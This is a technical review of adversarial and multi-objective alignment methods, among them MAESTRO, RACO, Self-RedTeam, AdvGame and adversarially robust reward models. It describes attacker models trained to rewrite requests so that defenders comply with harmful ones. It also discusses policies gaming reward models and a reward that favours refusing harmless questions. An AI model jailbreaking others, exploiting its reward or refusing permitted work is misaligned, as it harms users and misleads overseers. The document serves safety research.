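On BeaverTails, MAESTRO is well ahead on both measures. It kept its lead when Lee and colleagues rescored the harmless–helpful responses with reward models that no method had trained on. MAESTRO is also at or near the top in the plotted fronts for HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. On summaries, it comes fourth of five on the worst trade-off, which its adversary is meant to improve. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a lack of conflict between the two summary rewards, which rank a pair of responses the same way 44% of the time. That is close to the 50% expected from unrelated rewards, compared with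 26% for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails. When a model does about equally well at every trade-off, the adversary's choice of weights makes little difference.

MAESTRO took 8.95 hours on one A100 graphics processor, compared with 18.5 to 20.4 hours for the methods in the table and 102 hours for training a separate model at each of eleven trade-offs. MAESTRO saves time by training a single model once. This takes about as long as one of the eleven separate runs, each of which took about 9.3 hours. Training with a fixed distribution of trade-offs would be just as fast.

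### Adversarial against fixed sampling

The argument for an adversary begins with a lemma: a model can have a higher average score than another and still do worse on rare, hard trade-offs. Suppose 10% of trade-offs are hard. One model scores 1.0 on the easy trade-offs and 0.3 on the hard ones, for an average of 0.93. Another scores 0.8 and 0.5, for an average of 0.77. Training on the average favors the first model, although it does worse on the hard trade-offs. Experiments are needed to show whether language models face such choices.

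Lee and colleagues tested this by training the same model with fixed distributions of weights, and found that none was best for both pairs of objectives. Sampling near even weights, with parameters (5, 5), worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, it produced a collapsed front, in which changing the weights hardly changed the scores. Sampling near the extremes, with parameters (0.5, 0.5), restored the spread for that pair.

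The ablation compares MAESTRO with three fixed distributions on HH-RLHF. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs of objectives. Lee and colleagues call the gap modest for harmlessness and helpfulness and substantial for humour and helpfulness, but they show it only as plotted fronts. They give no worst-case scores for the fixed runs, so the paper does not quantify the adversary's contribution. MAESTRO's large leads over Panacea in the table do not isolate that contribution, because the two methods also feed the weights to the model differently.

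When a developer has only two objectives, the adversary mostly saves them from having to search over fixed distributions. That search is short, but it gets harder with each objective added.

It is also unclear why the adversary works for humour and helpfulness. Lee and colleagues observe that weighted rewards on BeaverTails are lowest near even trade-offs, and conclude that the adversary concentrates there. Yet sampling near even trade-offs was the worst fixed choice for humour and helpfulness on HH-RLHF. The paper does not report how the two Dirichlet parameters changed during training, which would help to resolve this.

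A low score doesn't always mean the model can improve, which is part of the difficulty. In the example with responses A and B, a perfect model that takes the objectives' weights as input scores 1 when one objective has all the weight but only 0.5 when the weights are even. The adversary would keep sampling even weights although the model can't do any better on them. An adversary that chose the weights with the largest gap between the model's score and the best achievable score wouldn't have this problem, but estimating the best achievable score means training a separate model for each trade-off, which MAESTRO was designed to avoid.

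### Handling conflict without a weight adversary

Objectives can also conflict within a single training step. Suppose a model has two parameters, the best direction for objective 1 is (1, 0), and the best direction for objective 2 is (−0.5, 1). With weights of 80% and 20%, the combined step is (0.7, 0.2). It improves objective 1 at a rate of 0.7 but worsens objective 2 at a rate of 0.15.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* corrects such steps with a method called RACO. RACO computes a DPO loss and its gradient for each objective, then searches near the weighted step for a direction that helps the least-improved objective. With a correction half as long as the original step, the example step becomes roughly (0.54, 0.53), which improves the objectives at rates of 0.54 and 0.26. RACO solves a small worst-case problem at each step, but it solves each one from scratch and never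 changes the user's weights.

RACO caps each objective's share of the correction at its user-given weight, to keep the correction from favouring an objective the user cares little about. If the correction would put 40% on objective 1 and 60% on objective 2, the cap reduces the 60% to 20%, which is a third of the new total. In the example above, however, the whole correction goes to objective 2. The cap shrinks it, but RACO then rescales it to its original length, so the cap has no effect when one objective gets the whole correction.

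By RACO's convergence theorem, any point where training settles is a critical point of the user's weighted loss. Ordinary weighted training aims for the same kind of point, so RACO changes how training proceeds more than the kind of point it reaches. The point is also Pareto-critical, meaning that no small step improves every objective at once, but it can still score very poorly on one of them. In the reported experiments, on summarisation and safety with Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, RACO achieved better trade-offs than existing methods, but this does not show that every objective met a minimum score.

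Another way to choose weights is to define a target set of scores and weight each objective by its shortfall, as Blackwell's algorithm does. If two objectives should each reach 0.5 and the policy scores 0.3 and 0.45, the shortfalls are 0.2 and 0.05, so the weights are 80% and 20%. *Projection Optimization* (2025), named for the step of finding the nearest point in the target set, applies this approach to several objectives and several groups. The method shifts weight to the objectives that are furthest behind, as an adversary would, but has no separate adversary to tune.

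*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains a population of policies with different weights instead of settling on a single compromise. On simulated control tasks, it learns a separate reward model from each teacher's comparisons. Training adjusts the weights to spread the policies along the Pareto front, and each user then picks one. This is practical for small control policies but takes a lot of compute for language models, which is why MAESTRO puts the weights in the prompt.

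### What a reward score leaves out

Most of these methods assume that each objective has a consistent reward, so they test for conflict between objectives but not for preference cycles within a single objective. In the earlier three-response cycle, all the Bradley–Terry scores are equal. An adversary that chooses weights using only those scores would therefore rate "always A" as no worse than an even mixture, even though "always C" beats "always A" two times in three.

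These problems have no opposing policy, but a developer could reintroduce comparisons by measuring the learner's win rate against a frozen model on each objective. An adversary could then weight these win rates as it would rewards, but any guarantee would cover only that frozen opponent. PROSPER adds a computed opponent and picks the worst objective separately for each prompt. The group methods use one set of weights for the whole dataset, so they can miss a policy that fails on different objectives for different prompts.

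### Average performance and noisy objectives

Focusing on the worst objective can lower the average, as it does by 0.16 in the lemma's example. The experiments show little sign of this. MaxMin-RLHF's majority groups did about as well as under a single reward model, and MAESTRO had the highest average on both BeaverTails pairs. But the methods compared also differ in other ways, so these results don't isolate the adversary's effect on the average.

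Ramesh and colleagues expect drawbacks in some applications and offer a compromise objective that gives weight χ to the worst group and 1 − χ to a fixed average. They acknowledge that their method has no significant advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn.

Noise may be the more serious problem. Suppose the labels for one group are coin flips. A policy can do no better on them than predict even odds, which gives a DPO loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the loss on a clean group is 0.39, the noisy group has the higher loss in every round, and training can't change that. With a step size of 0.1, the adversary has put 95% of the weight on the noisy group after 100 rounds. When the adversary uses win rates instead, noise can hide the objective that needs improvement, as in the earlier example of a noisy judge.

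A reward can also be consistently wrong. Lee and colleagues found that the harmlessness reward for HH-RLHF favours refusing harmless questions, such as one on the health benefits of yogurt, while a different harmlessness model penalises the same refusals. The fault affects every method they trained on that dataset, including the harmless–helpful half of the ablation. An adversary that sampled more harmlessness-heavy trade-offs would train the model on this mistake more often. Adikari and colleagues report that LEMUR tolerates noisy labels, but it has no adversary that could steer training towards them.

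The compromise objective of Ramesh and colleagues limits how much weight the adversary can shift to a noisy group. With two groups, equal fixed weights and χ = 0.5, each group's weight stays between 25% and 75%, so the clean group in the example keeps at least a quarter of the weight however noisy the other group is. How to choose χ for a given application remains an open question.

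## Experiments with a separately trained adversary

An adversary that only shifts weight between objectives needs almost no extra computing, but one that writes text has to be a language model. AdvGame trains such an adversary alongside a defender, which has to answer ordinary requests helpfully and handle harmful ones safely. The adversary learns to phrase requests so that the defender confuses the two. The defender became much safer, but it gained most of that safety even in a run where the adversary never learned to attack.

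### New prompts and rival responses

A model can stay safe on every prompt and still produce worse responses than a rival. For example, a model might answer every harmful request with a one-word refusal, however the user disguises the request. A rival that also refuses but then offers safe, related information would beat it on helpfulness nearly every time. Conversely, a model might beat every rival on its training prompts and still give dangerous instructions when someone rewords a request.

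The order of play also differs, because the model receives the prompt before it answers and can respond differently to each attack. The ideal policy gives the best response to every prompt, so it does not depend on which prompts the attacker sends. An attacker is useful because training covers only a tiny share of possible prompts, and the attacker can steer training towards those the model handles badly.

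A model answers without access to its rival's response, which is why no policy in the earlier example with two conflicting objectives can guarantee more than 1/4 on its worst objective. Harder prompts would not change that figure, so success with an adversary that writes prompts is weak evidence that training needs an adversary that writes rival responses.

### A zero-sum game between two models

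Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, trained two separate language models against each other. The adversary writes a prompt x, the defender answers with y, and they compete over

max over π of min over μ of E[ r(x, y) − D(x) ]

Here μ is the adversary's distribution over prompts. In safety training, r is the probability a classifier assigns to the response being safe. D(x) is higher when a prompt is less like earlier ones, so the adversary does best with prompts that are both damaging and new. Without D(x), its best strategy is to repeat the one prompt on which the defender does worst.

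Zheng and colleagues prove that the average policies come within order 1/√T of an equilibrium after T rounds. The proof needs no symmetry because each player has its own learner. However, it assumes exact optimisation in every round, and the practical algorithm returns the last pair of models instead of the averages.

### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains one network as both attacker and defender. In its method, Self-RedTeam, the model plays the attacker by rewriting a harmful or harmless request, then plays the defender by answering the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. The WildGuard classifier labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The defender loses reward for harmful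 responses, for complying with harmful prompts and for refusing harmless ones. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses. Separate rewards encourage the attacker to preserve the intent of the original request and both roles to use the right format.

Sharing one network saves memory, but the symmetry argument for one objective doesn't justify it here, because the two players have different tasks.

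Liu and colleagues prove that at equilibrium the defender responds safely to every prompt, provided that an unsafe response gets a reward of −1 and a plain refusal gets at least 0. The proof assumes the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt. If the defender samples its responses, the proof shows only that its average reward on each prompt is at least 0. For example, a defender that gives a helpful answer with reward 1 in 60% of samples and an unsafe answer with reward −1 in the other 40% averages 0.2. An attacker that can hold the defender to 0 with a different prompt has no reason to use this one, so the unsafe answers can persist at equilibrium. The theorem also doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

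To test whether changing attacks help, they also trained the defender on a fixed set of prompts. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns use WildJailbreak, a dataset of both disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that look harmful. The supervised data are the original model's answers to harmless requests.

| Training | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval |
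|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 99.2% | 33.4% |
| Fixed prompts | 59.4% | 98.5% | 22.9% |
| Self-play | 31.8% | 94.0% | 20.7% |
| Fixed prompts and supervised data | 56.6% | 99.2% | 35.6% |
| Self-play and supervised data | 48.9% | 97.9% | 34.9% |

Self-play alone greatly improves safety but lowers the model's AlpacaEval score by over a third. Adding the supervised data restores that score but removes much of the safety gain, leaving self-play about eight points ahead of fixed prompts. Part of this lead may come from extra data, since the attacker's prompts increased the number of training examples by 50%.

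Adapting to a changing defender made the attacker's tactics more varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, a single tactic accounted for 86% of its attacks, but in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

### Why AdvGame separates the players

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) trains the attacker and defender simultaneously as separate models. For each original request, the attacker writes two prompts and the defender gives two responses to each prompt. A judge model compares the responses in pairs. If the original request is harmless, the judge prefers the response that complies more fully. If it is harmful, the judge prefers the better "deflection", a response that engages with the user but offers safe, related information instead of what they asked for.

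In a zero-sum game, the attacker would gain whenever the defender did badly, even if the defender only wrote gibberish. Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy. They instead reward the attacker for making the defender treat a request as the wrong kind, by complying with a harmful one or deflecting a harmless one. The difference is easiest to see with made-up scores out of ten for three responses to a harmful request:

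| Response | Defender's score | Attacker's score, zero-sum | Attacker's score, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, informative deflection | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Harmful instructions | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the zero-sum version, the attacker scores as much for gibberish as for harmful instructions, but in AdvGame it scores nothing for gibberish. The players' scores in AdvGame add up to 9 for the first two responses and 0 for gibberish, so the game is not zero-sum. Paulus and colleagues also call it asymmetric because the players have different aims that are not exact opposites.

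With this change, the attacker is no longer trained to minimise the defender's reward, so an equilibrium doesn't automatically protect the defender against the worst possible prompts. Paulus and colleagues show that a unique equilibrium exists, but the defender in that equilibrium is given the original request and told whether it was harmful. In practice, the defender receives only the rewritten prompt and has to infer the rest.

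They give several reasons for not sharing parameters. Updates for one role can interfere with the other, and a shared model may learn to refuse to write attacks. The standard Llama-3.1-8B would not write attacks, but using separate models let them use a version of Llama without its safety training as the attacker and keep the standard one as the defender.

They also argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted "will necessarily be unsafe" as a defender. "Necessarily" seems too strong, because Self-RedTeam's shared models became safer on standard tests. But those tests don't include the attacker's instructions, so they can't rule out the danger.

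### Helpfulness and safety scores

Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame with Self-RedTeam on two base models. The HarmBench and WildJailbreak columns show how often disguised harmful requests succeed, so lower is better. Higher is better in the other columns, the last of which covers harmless WildJailbreak requests. The AdvGame-GRPO variant trains on a score for each response instead of on comparisons.

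| Model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 55.5 | 29.9 | 31.6% | 69.6% | 100.0% |
| Self-RedTeam | 52.2 | 28.6 | 16.8% | 41.1% | 98.4% |
| AdvGame-GRPO | 51.5 | 25.4 | 14.9% | 22.3% | 93.6% |
| AdvGame | 61.3 | 27.6 | 4.7% | 8.5% | 94.4% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 33.6 | 29.9 | 25.0% | 58.6% | 98.8% |
| Self-RedTeam | 13.6 | 13.1 | 14.9% | 11.5% | 72.8% |
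| AdvGame-GRPO | 20.7 | 18.3 | 1.7% | 1.5% | 45.6% |
| AdvGame | 41.0 | 32.8 | 7.4% | 6.4% | 69.9% |

On Qwen, AdvGame is much safer than Self-RedTeam and does better on Arena-Hard, but it answers harmless requests four percentage points less often. Two attack methods that keep rewriting a readable prompt until it works succeeded 7% to 10% of the time against AdvGame and 37% to 40% against Self-RedTeam. A third method produces unreadable strings, which AdvGame's attacker does not learn to write. It succeeded about equally often against both, at 25% and 23%.

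None of these comparisons isolates the effect of giving the players separate parameters, because AdvGame and Self-RedTeam also differ in their rewards, judge, loss function and computing budget. AdvGame-GRPO is the closest match, but it still combines separate models with a non-zero-sum game, and on Qwen it also uses a different judge from Self-RedTeam. Its results on Qwen are mixed, with fewer successful attacks but lower helpfulness scores and more refusals. Researchers could isolate the effect of separate parameters by running AdvGame with one network in both roles and changing nothing else.

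The Llama comparison is less reliable than the Qwen one. Paulus and colleagues used the original Self-RedTeam model for Qwen but had to train their own for Llama from the public code. Their version lost almost 17 points on AlpacaEval and answered 73% of harmless WildJailbreak requests, whereas Liu and colleagues report a loss of about three points and a response rate of 94%. The two papers' evaluations differ in some details, but their Qwen results agree much more closely.

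### What training the attacker adds

AdvGame's ablations on Qwen provide a better-controlled comparison. In one run, Paulus and colleagues trained the attacker only to use the correct format, so it kept writing new prompts but never learned which ones worked. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. DAN is a set of jailbreak prompts that users have shared.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
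|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker never learns to attack | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each response separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Current models write the training text | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Without a trained attacker, the defender still achieved 82% to 99% of the full method's reduction in successful attacks. Its Arena-Hard score was about the same, at 61.8 compared with 61.3 for the full method. Training the attacker roughly halved the remaining failures on WildJailbreak, but pairwise judging and using averaged models to write the training text both mattered more.

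This ablation may understate the attacker's value because all three benchmarks use fixed prompts. A trained attacker might help most against attacks that adapt to the defender, but the published results for adaptive attacks don't include the run with the untrained attacker.

### Over-refusal, instability and cost

AdvGame's largest side effect is on Llama, where the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests that the defender answers falls from 98.8% to 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to Llama's weak attacker, which finds fewer harmless prompts that look dangerous, so the defender trains on fewer of them. They note that Self-RedTeam has a similar gap between Llama and Qwen, and suggest adding more varied harmless prompts to the training data. They left this remedy out to isolate the interaction between the two players, so their explanation is untested. On XSTest, which checks for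 over-refusal of harmless requests with alarming wording, the Llama defender improved from 84.4% to 88.0%.

Joint training can be stable, depending on the training method and on which versions of the models write the training text. AdvGame is safer when a moving average of each model's past versions writes the text. With AdvGame-GRPO, the moving average instead raises the success rate of HarmBench attacks from 14.9% to 33.6%. Even without it, AdvGame-GRPO's rewards fluctuated much more during training than AdvGame's.

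The computing budgets also differ greatly. AdvGame ran on 16 H200 GPUs for up to 48 hours, or 768 GPU-hours. Self-RedTeam used four H200s for two to four hours, or 8 to 16 GPU-hours. A second model explains only part of this difference, because AdvGame also allows up to 1,000 training steps, while Self-RedTeam stops after 200.

Paulus and colleagues reply that joint training unavoidably takes extra resources but also produces an attacker that developers can reuse to test other models. With ten attempts per request, this attacker got a harmful response from the original Qwen model on 55.6% of HarmBench requests, compared with 45% to 62% for three established attack methods. A reusable attacker is a good reason to train one if developers need it for testing, but it doesn't make the defender any safer.

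### Training the scorer against attacks

Developers can also train the reward model adversarially, because the policy acts as an adversary when it exploits the reward model's errors. To prepare the reward model for this, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, edit its training responses with changes such as altered spellings, word swaps and unrelated sentences. When an edited response scores higher than the original, the reward model incurs a penalty equal to the squared difference. For example, if the original scores 2.0 and the edited version 2.5, the penalty is 0.25 before weighting. Tamber and colleagues also train the model on small disturbances to the numerical representations of words, and neither method requires a second model trained as an attacker.

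The resulting reward models are harder to fool, but attacks still often succeed. On a three-billion-parameter reward model, an attack that searches through simple edits succeeded 62.7% of the time, down from 93.3%. An attack that uses a language model to suggest word replacements still succeeded 97% of the time, but it needed an average of 83 edits instead of 49.

Tamber and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B with an ordinary reward model and with the more robust ones. The policies trained with robust reward models drifted less from the reference policy. At the weaker of two KL penalties, an AI judge preferred the responses of the policy trained with the medium-strength robust reward model 46.3% of the time and those of the policy trained with the ordinary one 42.6% of the time, with the rest ties. At the stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The differences are statistically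 significant but small. Reduced exploitation of the reward model explains the smaller drift more plausibly than reduced learning does, because policies that had learned less should not have produced better responses.

A trained adversary can also attack the scorer. Tamber and colleagues describe Adv-RM, an earlier method by Bukharin and colleagues, which trains a policy to write poor responses that receive high scores and then uses them to train the reward model. This adversary is trained to exploit the scorer's mistakes rather than to write better answers than the learner. A trained opponent in the preference game could also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, because its reward would depend on the judge's verdicts. If the judge overrated long answers, the opponent could win by writing longer ones, and the learner would have to do the same to keep up. PROSPER's opponent is less likely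 to cause this problem because its penalty keeps it close to the reference policy.
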